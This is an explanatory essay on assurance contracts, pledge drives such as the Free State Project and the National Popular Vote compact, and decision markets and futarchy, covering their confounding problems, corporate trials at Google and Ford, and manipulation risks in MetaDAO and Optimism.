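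Of the 20 groups that used conditions, 14 settled on a stable outcome, and all 14 outcomes were Pareto optimal. However, only about half the messages people sent were of the cautious kind his theory assumes, so it predicted the final outcomes better than the process that led to them. *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) also reports higher contributions than under voluntary giving. *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos, 2022) extends the idea to graded pledges, in which a person offers a certain amount if the group's total reaches another amount. The 2019 working-paper version reports that almost 80% of outcomes were Pareto optimal when people had complete information.

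The main limitation is that the computer in Reischmann's experiment carried out the pledges automatically, so nobody could pledge to contribute if three others did and then keep her points when they did. Reischmann (2015), in *The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods*, counts it as an advantage that the mechanism needs no institution with the power to force people to take part. But it still needs a way to make people keep their pledges. The experiment also compared the mechanism with voluntary giving and not with an assurance contract, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism works better than an assurance contract.

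### Twenty thousand signatures

In 2001, Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to one small state and change its politics. People joined his Free State Project by stating their "solemn intent" to move within five years of the project reaching 20,000 signatures. New Hampshire Public Radio's *You Asked, We Answered* describes this as an assurance contract but calls its wording vague. The pledge required no deposit, and people who changed their minds could withdraw, according to the Sun Journal.

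About 5,000 people had signed by 2003, when they chose New Hampshire. The organisers had hoped for 20,000 signatures by 2006. Reason's *The Free State Project Gets Halfway There* reported that they had only 10,000 in early 2010. They reached the target on 3 February 2016, and Motherboard (2016) reported that signers now had five years to move.

Most signers didn't move in time. The Free State Project announced in 2016 that almost 2,000 people had already moved. In October 2021, eight months after the five years ended, Kitch (2021), in *When it began, 'I had no idea what it would look like'*, gave a figure of 5,223 but warned that there was no precise tally. Kitch dates that count to 2016, but it is probably from a later year, because it is far above the project's own figure for 2016. If it is right for 2021, at most about 3,200 of the 18,000 signers who hadn't yet moved in 2016, fewer than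 one in five, did so in time. In March 2026, the Concord Monitor reported the organisation's estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 people had moved over 25 years.

The organisers had also relaxed the pledge before the target was in reach. In 2014, when the drive was still more than 4,300 signatures short, Sorens wrote on the Free State Project's website that the statement "isn't a promise". He said people should sign if they thought they had a better than 50% chance of being able to move within seven years, and that they needn't live in the state full-time. Miscellany Blue's *Jason Sorens lowers the bar* suggested that he read the pledge this way because the drive was short of signatures. Making a pledge easier to sign can attract more signatures, but each one is then weaker evidence that someone will move. Even by Sorens's test, 20,000 signers should have produced more than 10,000 movers, though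 he did say that 5,000 activists would be enough to make a difference.

An earlier and stricter pledge seems to have done better. Around 2006, the project recruited 1,000 people who agreed, according to Reason's *Free State Update*, to move within two years without waiting for the other 19,000. The Free State Project's *Our History* credits this campaign with over 400 movers by 2008. The people who pledged were probably the keenest members, so the shorter deadline may not fully explain the result.

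The target of 20,000 was also never a real threshold, unlike a dike's full height, because people who most wanted to live among other libertarians could benefit by moving early. A mover first won a seat in the state legislature in 2006, ten years before the drive reached its target. Many of those still elsewhere in 2016 presumably had strong reasons to stay where they were. In The Dartmouth's *Free State Project reaches goal* (2016), Sorens said the project would close once 20,000 people had arrived. It is still recruiting, and its *Statement of Intent* no longer mentions a threshold.

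### 270 electoral votes

The threshold matters much more in the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. An American president needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes, and most states give all of theirs to the candidate who wins the state. A state joins the compact by passing a law that gives its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote instead, but the law takes effect only when the member states together have at least 270. The national winner then becomes president whatever the other states do. A state that switched alone could give its votes to a candidate its own voters had rejected, and that candidate might still lose.

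Virginia joined the compact in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort to ensure only popular vote winners become president*). The compact now has 18 states and the District of Columbia, with 222 electoral votes by the Center for American Progress's count, 48 short of the 270 it needs. According to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes Needed*, it will govern an election only if all 270 are in force on 20 July of that year. The campaign suggests that the remaining votes could come in 2027 from Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, which together have 61. These states are closely contested, and candidates might give them less attention under a national vote. The states with the least to lose may have joined already, which would make the last 48 votes harder to get than the first 222.

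Because the compact has never taken effect, nobody knows how well its members would comply. Compliance would be hardest when a state's own voters had backed the loser of the national vote. Its officials would then face strong pressure to ignore the compact, although state law would bind them to it, not just a statement of intent. Many treaties similarly come into force only after enough governments have ratified them.

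### What would make people follow through?

A deposit is the closest substitute for escrow. Suppose each researcher who signs the journal pledge puts down a deposit and loses it if the drive reaches its target but she doesn't move. In the version where she does best by staying behind, a deposit worth more than 2 is enough if she is certain the move will succeed. It has to be worth more than 2.3 if she thinks success is 90% likely, and more than 3.5 if she thinks it is 50% likely, because she then also risks moving to a journal that fails. Someone would have to decide whether publishing one paper in each journal counts as moving. A deposit also discourages people from signing. The Free State Project would probably have needed even longer to find 20,000 people willing to put money down, but more of them would probably have moved.

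Publicity can help if other people can see who has kept their word. People would be far more likely to notice a member of the compact giving its electoral votes to the wrong candidate than one of 20,000 Free Staters failing to move.

How hard the act is also matters. Once a state has passed the law, complying with the compact takes little money or effort, though it may be politically painful. Moving to New Hampshire can mean giving up a job and leaving friends and family. People's circumstances also change while they wait. Sorens was 24 when he proposed the project and in his late thirties when it reached its target, and he told NHPR that most of the people in the first online discussions were no longer active. State laws can outlast such a delay, though a later legislature may repeal them. An organiser of individual pledges could set an expiry date and ask people to renew, so that signatures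 from people who have lost interest don't count towards the target.

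## Can betting markets choose the better policy?

A pledge helps people who already know which arrangement they want. Researchers unsure whether an open journal would serve them better would need to settle that first, and a betting market is one way to pool what people know.

### From a price to a probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 80% likely values the contract at 80 cents, so she will buy it at 70. Someone who thinks it is 60% likely will sell at that price. Their trades move the price until buying and selling balance, which is why people read a price of 70 cents as a rough consensus that the event is 70% likely. A bank can issue these contracts without risk by selling them in pairs for $1. One contract in each pair pays if the event happens and the other pays if it doesn't, so the bank always owes exactly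 $1 per pair.

People who stake more money move the price more. This favours confident traders, who lose money and influence if they are usually wrong, but it also favours rich ones. Robin Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000) adds that reading a price as a probability ignores whether a dollar is worth more to traders if the event happens than if it doesn't. A contract that pays out if there is a financial crash could cost more than the probability of a crash suggests, because people need money most after a crash.

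Hanson's case for these markets rests partly on American presidential elections, where betting prices beat major polls in 451 of 596 comparisons. In *Questions about Futarchy* (2005), the statistician Andrew Gelman called this comparison a little misleading, because a poll measures current opinion rather than forecasting the result.

### Two markets for one decision

A prediction market estimates what will happen, and a decision market does this for each possible decision. In Hanson's example, a company is deciding whether to sack its chief executive. In one market, people trade its shares on condition that he leaves by the end of the quarter, and in another on condition that he stays. When the quarter ends, the exchange cancels every trade in the market whose condition wasn't met and returns what the traders put in. A trader in the "sacked" market can therefore ignore every case in which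 the chief executive keeps his job.

Cancelling trades when a condition isn't met makes the price a conditional estimate. Suppose a contract pays $1 if profits rise, but all trades are cancelled unless the company sacks its chief. If traders think there is a 50% chance that he is sacked and a 30% chance that he is sacked and profits rise, the contract is worth 30/50 of a dollar, or 60 cents.

Hanson imagines a company charter that obliges the board to sack the chief executive if the "sacked" price is clearly higher than the "kept" price for 90% of the last week of a quarter. Employees could trade anonymously, but the chief executive would have to trade under his own name. The charter addresses two failures Yudkowsky describes. Directors often owe their seats to the chief executive and gain little by removing him, so Hanson would require them to follow the prices. A junior employee who knows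 that the chief executive is incompetent may have no safe way to say so, but he can make money by trading on what he knows.

### Hanson's futarchy

Futarchy applies the same method to a whole country. Voters elect representatives, who define a numerical measure of national welfare and oversee its measurement. People can then propose policies, perhaps for a fee. For each proposal, traders buy and sell an asset that will eventually pay out according to measured welfare. They do this in two markets, one where trades stand only if the policy passes and one where they stand only if it doesn't. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the policy becomes law immediately and the exchange cancels the trades in the second. Traders in the first market can then keep or sell their assets, which gain value if the country does well.

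Hanson wants companies to try the idea first, then government agencies, then countries. A central bank, for example, could run three markets each week, one for raising interest rates, one for lowering them and one for leaving them alone. It would pay traders according to later growth, unemployment and inflation.

In *Futarchy*, Hanson argues that even rich countries often adopt policies that hurt almost everyone, although some people foresaw the harm. Putting those people in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because they might serve themselves and might not remain the best informed. A betting market doesn't require anyone to identify the experts in advance, because people who realize they know little stay out and those who overestimate their knowledge eventually lose their money.

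### When the decision is itself a clue

The main objection is that a board needs to know what sacking the chief would do to the company, whereas the price estimates what the company will be worth in the cases where the board sacks him. These two numbers can differ if the board acts on something that traders don't know. (People in hospital are sicker than people at home, but it doesn't follow that hospitals made them ill.)

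Suppose a company is equally likely to be healthy or struggling, and only the board knows which. Firing the chief executive adds 10 to the company's value in either case, but the board is much more likely to fire him if the company is struggling.

| | Company is sound | Company is ailing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the chief goes | 110 | 60 | 85 |
| Value if he stays | 100 | 50 | 75 |
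| Chance that the board sacks him | 20% | 80% | 50% |

If the board sacks him, there is an 80% chance that the company is ailing, so shares in the "sacked" market are worth 0.2 × 110 + 0.8 × 60 = 70. If the board keeps him, there is an 80% chance that the company is sound, so shares in the "kept" market are worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90. A board that follows these prices will keep a chief whom it should sack. The traders haven't made a mistake, because anyone who paid 85 for shares in the "sacked" market, which is what the company would be worth on average without him, would lose 15 on average whenever the trade went ahead.

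The 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, by Anders_H, shows that the same thing can happen when traders all have the same information. Its example is a market on whether North Korea would attack an American city if Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush won the 2016 election. The example has seven equally likely states of the world, and the winner doesn't affect whether an attack happens in any of them.

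| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un stays in power | 2 states, attack in 1 | 2 states, attack in 1 |
| A rival overthrows Kim | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| Chance of attack given the winner | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The chance of an attack would be 2/7 if someone intervened to install either candidate. But Bush is more likely to win if Kim has fallen, so the market makes Bush look safer. Kim's fall is a confounder, meaning it affects both the decision and the outcome.

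Traders could price the risk of an attack separately for each possible fate of Kim. If he stays in power, the risk is 1/2 under either candidate. He stays with probability 4/7, which gives the correct overall risk of 2/7 for both. Anders_H doubts that this is practical, because people may disagree about what the confounders are and the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders. Ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 markets for each candidate, and the exchange would have to cancel the trades in almost all of them.

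### Does it help to let the prices decide?

Anders_H thought that committing in advance to choose the president solely on the market's prices would work in theory. Hanson gives much the same reply in his post *Decision Selection Bias*. He agrees that the bias exists but says it arises only when the decision draws on information that the prices don't contain. He would therefore either let the prices decide or have the decision-makers trade, so that the prices reflect what they know.

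Both remedies work for the company. If the board commits to following the prices, sacking the chief no longer reveals anything about the company's health, and the shares are worth 85 if he goes and 75 if he stays. If the board instead reveals that the company is ailing, the shares are worth 60 if he goes and 50 if he stays. Either way, traders can see that sacking him adds 10.

Hanson also thinks that the bias is rare. In one example, designed as a worst case, the decision depends on exactly what the company would be worth either way, and the prices still point to the wrong choice. In most of the other patterns he draws, the problem disappears. His drawings show that the bias needs particular conditions, but not how often real decisions meet them. Those conditions may be common, since boards tend to sack chief executives when companies are in trouble, and governments tend to pass emergency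 measures during crises.

Other critics argue that the bias can survive even when prices alone determine the decision. Suppose the organisers will flip whichever of two coins has the higher price and pay $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. There is a 10% chance that somebody will discover which kind of coin B is before the market closes, and traders expect the organisers to flip B unless it is found to be the tails kind. A bet on B then goes ahead 95.9% of the time. It is worth 59/95.9 of a dollar, or about 61.5 cents, because buyers get their money back in some of the cases where they would have lost. B therefore has the higher price even though A is more likely to land heads.

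This argument is convincing for early prices but less so for the last one. Once the market is about to close and everyone knows no more news is coming, coin B is worth 59 cents again. Hanson therefore recommends reading prices over a short period that traders know about in advance, and paying extra for information just before it. His own company charter uses prices from a whole week, which would leave more time for the problem to arise.

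A harsher criticism is that futarchy is parasitic on whatever it governs. Suppose someone proposes a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would slightly lower national welfare. Welfare will be 80 if the economy is strong and 60 if it is weak, each equally likely, and the statue would subtract 1. If traders believe that the statue passes in 70% of strong economies and 30% of weak ones, they expect welfare of 0.7 × 79 + 0.3 × 59 = 73 if it passes and 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 60 = 66 if it doesn't. So they approve the statue even though they all know it is a waste. Their belief is partly self-fulfilling, and people with private information about the economy profit from it while the country pays for the statue. By the same reasoning, traders might reject a useful bailout because they take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

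This works only if approval reveals something about the economy that isn't already reflected in both prices. If the prices reflect everything traders know when the market closes, the two contracts are worth 69 and 70, and the proposal to build the statue fails. The critics reply that information is most scattered in the cases where a market would be most useful. Neither side has settled how much of that information would still be missing from the prices at the time of the decision. Hanson says theory can only partly answer this, and he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

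### Deciding by dice

Medical researchers deal with confounders by choosing at random who gets a drug, and a decision market can do something similar. Hanson once suggested rolling two dice and, if both came up one, flipping a coin to make the decision. Traders would bet only on what would happen if the coin decided. Since the coin flip wouldn't depend on the company's health, shares would again be worth 85 if the chief went and 75 if he stayed. But each of these markets would have only a 1 in 72 chance of going ahead, which gives traders little reason to tie up their money.

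Making a few decisions at random without separate markets helps much less. If a coin makes 5% of the company's decisions and the board makes the rest, the "sacked" price rises only from 70 to 70.75, and the "kept" price falls only from 90 to 89.25. The "sacked" price would exceed the "kept" price only if a coin made more than two-thirds of the decisions.

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson proposes that futarchy randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise accept. Occasionally skipping a good change seems less risky than imposing a bad one. A reader of the post asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the decision being random, and the company example suggests that it would. If 5% of the chiefs whom the board meant to sack are kept at random, the ordinary "kept" price falls only from 90 to about 88.6. A separate market for those chiefs would price the company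 at 60, and comparing that with 70 in the "sacked" market correctly favors sacking them. But the condition for that separate market would be met only 2.5% of the time.

Randomising also solves the problem of people lying to influence the decision. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. Experts revise the forecasts one after another, and the manager pays each for improving on the previous forecast. The forecasts stand at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she is honest, the manager hires B and pays her nothing, because she didn't improve B's forecast. If she pretends that B's chance is below 70%, the manager hires A and pays her for correcting A's forecast, and nobody finds out how B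 would have done.

The manager can remove this temptation by sometimes hiring the developer with the lower forecast, and dividing each payment by the probability she had assigned to hiring the developer she chose. Suppose she pays experts $10,000 times the amount by which they reduce a forecast's squared error, which is a standard measure of accuracy, and charges those who increase it. The table gives the expert's average payoff.

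| What the expert does | Manager always hires the higher forecast | Manager does so 95% of the time and adjusts payments |
|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | $0 | $100 |
| Lowers B's forecast to 69% | $100 | −$21 |

When she is honest under the second rule, her correction to A's forecast counts only 5% of the time but pays 20 times as much when it does. When she lies, she still gains $100 on average from A's forecast but loses $121 on B's, so she can't profit by changing who gets the job.

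Chen and colleagues prove that the manager's choice must involve some randomness. Othman and Sandholm had shown that if the manager always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest reporting each expert's best strategy. Chen and colleagues extend this to any decision rule that gives even one option no chance of being chosen. If the manager will never hire A, two experts who disagree only about A will receive the same payment whatever happens, so no payment can reward the one who tells the truth. Their guarantee covers only one report at a time, so an expert who trades repeatedly might still mislead the others first and profit from their mistakes later.

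Getting honest forecasts this way is expensive. The manager has to hire the worse developer 5% of the time. If experts cut A's forecast to zero, and she then hires A and A misses the deadline, she owes them $72,000 in total. If she gives A only a 1% chance of being hired, this rises to $360,000. The experts also face large risks. The honest expert gains $100 on average, but there is a 1.5% chance that the manager hires A, A finishes late and the expert owes $26,000. The proof assumes that experts care only about their average gain, which few people do with sums this large. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) treats these swings in payments, and the need to choose options that look worse, as reasons to look for a way to avoid randomising.

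Later designs make the method easier to use. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) replaces the scoring formula with contracts that people can buy and sell, and keeps the same average payoffs. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the organiser's risk to a third party. But an insurer can't make the manager follow the random draw, and Chen and colleagues doubt that any manager would hire the slower developer because of one. A legislature would find it even harder to pass a randomly selected law that traders expected to cause a recession.

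### What counts as welfare?

Traders can settle their bets only if somebody later measures the result. A company can use its share price, which its owners already care about. For a country, Hanson starts with a simple measure, the average of the square root of GDP over future years, with each year counting a few per cent less than the one before. The square root gives more weight to gains made when the country is poor, so a rise in GDP from 100 to 121 counts as much as a rise from 400 to 441. Representatives could add health, leisure, the environment and happiness to the measure. They would also have to decide how much to count foreigners, animals and people not yet born.

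Any measure creates an incentive to raise the number without improving what it stands for. A law that made neighbours pay each other for childcare they now swap for free would raise GDP without providing any more childcare. A broader measure might prevent this, but it could include things like happiness surveys, which are easier to influence than a count of deaths. Hanson wants independent agencies to do the measuring, with enough overlap between them to deter corruption. For smaller decisions, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests narrower measures, such as regional welfare or a stadium's profits, which are easier to check but leave more out.

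With a discount rate of 3% a year, harm a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as the same harm today. Traders may also be unwilling to tie up money for decades to correct a small pricing error, and they could not collect on a bet that a policy will end civilisation.

### Why knowing isn't moving

Hanson finds it hard to imagine that countries would adopt bad policies nearly as often if it were common knowledge that the policies were bad. The hundred researchers are a small-scale counterexample, since they can stay put even when it is common knowledge that they would all be better off at the open journal. A decision market could at best confirm what they already know. If traders thought the move had only a 2% chance of happening, the market might not do even that, because a trader who spotted a 10-cent error in the "move" market would expect to earn only a fifth of a cent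 from it.

A market on whether the move will succeed could do more, because its price publicly shows what people expect. In the original journal game, if the researchers believe a price of 70%, moving is worth 5.6 and staying is worth 3.6, so they move and the forecast comes true. If they believe a price of 10%, moving is worth 0.8 and staying is worth 4.8, so they stay and that forecast also comes true. Traders profit by guessing which equilibrium the group will reach, even if it is the worse one. In the version where those left behind gain most, no one would move even at a price of 100%.

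Under futarchy, a policy that wins in the market becomes law, so if traders expected open publishing to raise national welfare, the state could penalise researchers who didn't switch to it. The penalty would make researchers switch, and the market would only be used to choose the policy. Hanson doesn't claim more than this. He accepts that coordination may be a bigger problem for democracies than poor information, and says that futarchy would still be attractive if it didn't make coordination much worse and could coexist with reforms that improved it.

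There is no such state above countries. Hanson suggests that markets could help set a worldwide carbon tax by estimating future world output under different tax rates, but governments would still have to agree to charge it. He also suggests treaties in which each country gives another's welfare some weight in its own welfare measure, which would change the payoffs directly. In the divorcing couple's dilemma, where the payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0, if each spouse gives the other's payoff a weight of more than one half, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other does. But once one country had raised the weight it gives the other, the other would still gain, by its original measure, from lowering its own.

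## What happened when organisations tried prediction and decision markets?

Robin Hanson built what was probably the first corporate prediction market in 1990, for 18 people at Project Xanadu, a hypertext start-up. They bet on questions such as whether anyone would develop cold fusion by 1991. Later trials were much larger, and some tested whether the market beat the organisation's existing forecasts.

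### Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied three of the largest corporate markets. Google let all its employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as a target number of Gmail users. Ford invited staff from a few departments to forecast weekly sales of six models. At Koch Industries, which makes fuels, chemicals and building materials, a hand-picked group forecast economic figures and commodity prices. The published version of the study calls Koch "Firm X". Nobody staked their own money. Google raffled $10,000 in prizes each quarter, Ford gave out a few $100 gift cards, and Koch gave no prizes but publicised its best traders.

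| Company | Traders in all its markets | Forecasts compared | Who made the rival forecast | Market's reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2005–07 | 1,465 | Demand for products | Product managers | 27% |
| Ford, 2010 | 902 | Weekly car sales | Official sales forecaster | 26% |
| Koch, 2008–13 | 57 | Economic figures | Experts who helped to set up the bets | 8–9% |

Ford's market had the toughest competition, because the company planned its production around the official forecast. But the comparison covered only 78 forecasts, and a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally good. Google's result is much less likely to be luck, but its product managers were only choosing the ranges people would bet on, and they may not have tried as hard as a professional forecaster.

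Google's traders were too optimistic, mainly about deadlines. After allowing for other biases, they overestimated the chance that a project would finish on time by roughly 24 percentage points. People working on a project, and their friends, made a disproportionate share of the optimistic bets. They may have wanted to impress their managers, but optimism also rose after a good day for Google's shares, which suggests that mood contributed. More successful traders bet against the optimists, and the bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied.

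Ford's other market did worse. Employees bet on whether focus groups would like proposed car features, and Ford later said that it had dropped an in-car vacuum and a bike carrier because of the trading. But prices were far too high for features that divided the traders, and those features apparently never won enough support in the focus groups. After about two weeks, Ford began paying traders according to the market's own final price. That made the market a coordination game, because a trader who expects the price to end at 80 should bet on 80 whatever customers think of the feature.

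Better forecasts are useful only if somebody acts on them. Google had failed for six consecutive quarters to hire a certain senior executive, and its traders gave the next attempt very poor odds. An executive remarked on the traders' candour to the whole company, changed the plans for the job and filled it that quarter. Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to test whether markets regularly had this effect by randomly choosing which goals got a market, but Google had too few goals for the test to work.

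### Why Google's first market closed

Google's market was accurate and popular. Its creators had designed it for release to the public, but American gambling law was an obstacle, according to Schwarz in *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft jointly asked a federal regulator to legalise such markets, but after the financial crisis there was little support for loosening the rules on new financial products. Google's engineers moved on to other work, and the last bets paid out in 2011.

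Schwarz launched a second market at Google in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had used it by late 2022. He offered it to the teams that forecast how much computing equipment Google's data centres would need, where an error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that the market would be more accurate, but they were under more pressure to make the forecasts easy to explain and adjust than to make them accurate.

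In 2022, a contest on large language models began on Google's internal market. Six months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives much more than it surprised the employees who worked on such models. The executives could have learned from the contest what those employees knew, but most of its questions were about Google's own plans. Schwarz thinks the executives needed forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI. The market was still running in August 2024, and by then Anthropic had announced its own internal market.

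Elsewhere, some markets closed because of what they predicted. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle.

### A public market that never opened

The best-known attempt by a government ended before it produced any forecasts. In 2003, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. Traders would have bet on political, economic and military developments in the Middle East. In July, two senators denounced the market as a way to bet on terrorism and assassination, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. The episode showed that such a market can provoke enough political opposition to end it, but not whether its prices would have helped anyone.

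Private companies have since built large public markets on world events. Traders on one of them, Polymarket, exchanged $835 million in February 2025. Scott Alexander had predicted that markets like these would revolutionise society. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, he writes that they now exist and that he doesn't think their prices are bad, but that he doesn't feel revolutionised. Officials can read these prices for free, but nothing obliges them to act on them. Most bets are also about what will happen, whereas a minister choosing between two policies needs to know what each would do.

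### Optimism's five grants

Some cryptocurrency organisations have gone further and used market prices to make decisions. Optimism, which supports a family of linked blockchains, offered five grants of 100,000 OP (its own currency) for projects that would attract more deposits to those blockchains. In March 2025, traders forecast how much each project's deposits would grow over 84 days if it received a grant, and the five projects with the highest forecasts got the grants. Optimism's usual Grants Council ranked the same projects for comparison. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 22 candidates, but Weidener and Shilina's *Futarchy in decentralized science* counts 23.

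Optimism's bets used play money, which attracted more than 4,000 suspected bots. After Optimism removed them, 430 forecasters remained, and nearly nine in ten were new to its governance.

The market and the council had two projects in common in their top fives. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's five, mainly because of one project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. The market's choices included the two projects that grew most, but also the worst performer on either list.

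The forecasts were far too high. They implied that the five winners would gain a combined $239 million or so, but one reader of the results put the actual gain at about $31 million. Rocket Pool, the market's favourite, was forecast to gain $59 million and gained nothing. Optimism suggests that traders may have exaggerated because they had no money to lose, that the 50 million play tokens supplied to start trading may have skewed the forecasts, and that some traders may have been trying to win grants for particular projects. Inflated forecasts can still rank projects correctly, but less than a tenth of one per cent separated fifth place, which received a grant, from sixth, which did not.

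It is also unclear whether the grants did any good. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that their apparent effect was no longer statistically significant after accounting for each project's earlier growth. This may be partly because traders predicted how much a project would grow with a grant, not how much of that growth the grant would cause. A project that was going to gain $50 million anyway would rank above one that a grant would lift from nothing to $20 million.

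A council member objected that the comparison was unfair because the council had received little more than names on a spreadsheet. The member said that choosing projects at random would have been a better benchmark. Optimism replied that the council had been free to collect applications in its usual way.

### MetaDAO's record

MetaDAO, which opened in November 2023, uses real-money markets for more kinds of decision. It is a DAO, an organisation whose members hold tradable tokens and whose funds are largely controlled by software, and other DAOs use its markets too. Each proposal opens a "pass" market and a "fail" market in the organisation's token, which work like Hanson's "sacked" and "kept" markets. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, the software carries out the proposal if the average "pass" price is at least 3% above the "fail" price.

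Traders have used this power against outsiders and insiders. They rejected the investment firm Pantera Capital's offer to buy MetaDAO tokens, as Blockworks' *Lightspeed Newsletter* reported. They also voted to destroy some tokens against the wishes of MetaDAO's team. At mtnCapital, a fund launched through MetaDAO, they approved a plan to close the fund and return the money. Blockworks' *MetaDAO Token Transparency Filing* reports that traders also approved the founders' pay and agreed to give Hanson 0.1% of the token supply for two years of advice.

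The sums were small at first but grew quickly. By early 2025, the platform had handled 62 decisions for nine organisations, according to Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy*. In the version that opened in May 2024, the average decision attracted about $54,000 of trading, in trades of about $219 each. Trading on proposals rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*. By October 2026, decision markets of all kinds governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*.

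Growth in trading doesn't show that the markets chose well. MetaDAO had no council making the same decisions for comparison, and we can't tell from a token's price after a proposal passes what the price would have been if the proposal had failed. Weidener and Shilina tried to make such a comparison for VitaDAO, which funds biomedical research, and found that futarchy would have led to the same decision in every past case they examined. But nobody traded in their simulation, and they estimated the value of each option themselves, already knowing how the decisions had turned out.

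MetaDAO made decisions so slowly that it temporarily appointed two "benevolent dictators" to act on its behalf, according to *DAOs of Collective Intelligence?* (2024). Pine Analytics writes in *The Bull Case for $META* that trading dwindles when a token loses its following. A struggling organisation may therefore have the fewest traders when it has the hardest decisions to make.

### How a proposer can buy a decision

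Thin markets are easier to manipulate. Ben Hawkins once proposed to buy $50,000 of MetaDAO's tokens at less than the market price. A co-founder says in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* that Hawkins spent $250,000 trying to get the proposal through, much of it on buying in the "pass" market. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. The attempt may have cost him little, because "pass" trades are cancelled when a proposal fails.

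*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes five ways a proposer might succeed. In the simplest, he asks a DAO to pay his own consulting company $1 million for work it doesn't need. The DAO's tokens are worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and 98 cents if it passes. For the proposal to pass, the "pass" price has to be 2% higher than the "fail" price, so he offers to buy at $1.02 in the "pass" market, overpaying by 4 cents a token. If traders sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 on them but still gains $600,000 overall. They would have to sell him 25 million to wipe out his gain, and many holders would rather keep a slightly less valuable token than sell it.

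A proposer can also discourage opponents by being vague. Suppose he says that the terms of a deal must stay secret until the DAO approves it. A sceptic thinks there is a 60% chance that the deal is bad. If she sells a million tokens, she would earn $26,000 if the deal is bad but lose $60,000 if it is good. On average she would lose $8,400, so she doesn't sell, even though she thinks the deal is probably bad.

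In another version, the proposer promises useful work but does it only if enough traders bet against him. If the work would cost him $180,000 and propping up the price costs $120,000, he props up the price, takes the payment and skips the work. He can also exploit the gap between conditional and causal estimates by timing a proposal so that it tends to pass only if good news arrives.

The last method is a threat. A company that provides a DAO with trading services asks for $500,000 to continue work worth only $100,000, and says it will cause damage if the DAO refuses. The threat lowers the "fail" price from $1.00 to 96.5 cents. The "pass" price of 99 cents is now more than 2% higher, so the DAO pays. The traders have priced both outcomes correctly, but a DAO known for never giving in might not have received the threat.

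The post concludes that somebody has to screen proposals before trading starts, to reject vague terms and threats and make sure promises are enforceable. But screeners could let their own bad proposals through and block other people's, so the DAO would again have to trust a few people. The author knows of no other defence that covers all five methods.

One reader replied that the problem may be more theoretical than practical. He argued that if a DAO approves one rip-off, people will expect more and sell at a discount much larger than the amount taken. He recalled a request that might have cost his own organisation 1% or 2% of its value, and said he would have sold at a 5% to 10% discount if it had passed. The author answered that approving one bad proposal doesn't change the rule for the next. The reader's argument is still plausible if traders take the approval as evidence that the rule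 is easy to exploit.

MetaDAO already relies on some trusted people. A group account directed by its service company can upgrade the software, according to Blockworks, although a proposal can transfer that power.

### Who profits from stopping a manipulator?

Experiments with ordinary prediction markets are more reassuring. A manipulator who pays 70 cents for a contract worth 50 loses an average of 20 cents to the seller. Hanson and the economist Ryan Oprea argue that this potential profit attracts better-informed traders, so manipulation can make the price more accurate. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite a laboratory experiment by Hanson, Oprea and David Porter in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. In another, by Lian Jian and Rahul Sami, the effect depended on how closely the traders' private information was related. When people have apparently tried to manipulate public markets,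 other traders have bet against them and reduced the effect.

This protection is weaker when the price determines the decision. In the consulting example, traders who sell at $1.02 make 4 cents a token if the proposal passes. If they sell enough to defeat it, their trades are cancelled and they make nothing from the manipulator. They still protect the value of any tokens they own, but they would get the same benefit if other holders did the selling. Someone with 1% of the tokens has only $10,000 at stake in stopping a $1 million payment, and would rather leave the work to others. Defending the DAO is therefore a public good, like the town's dike.

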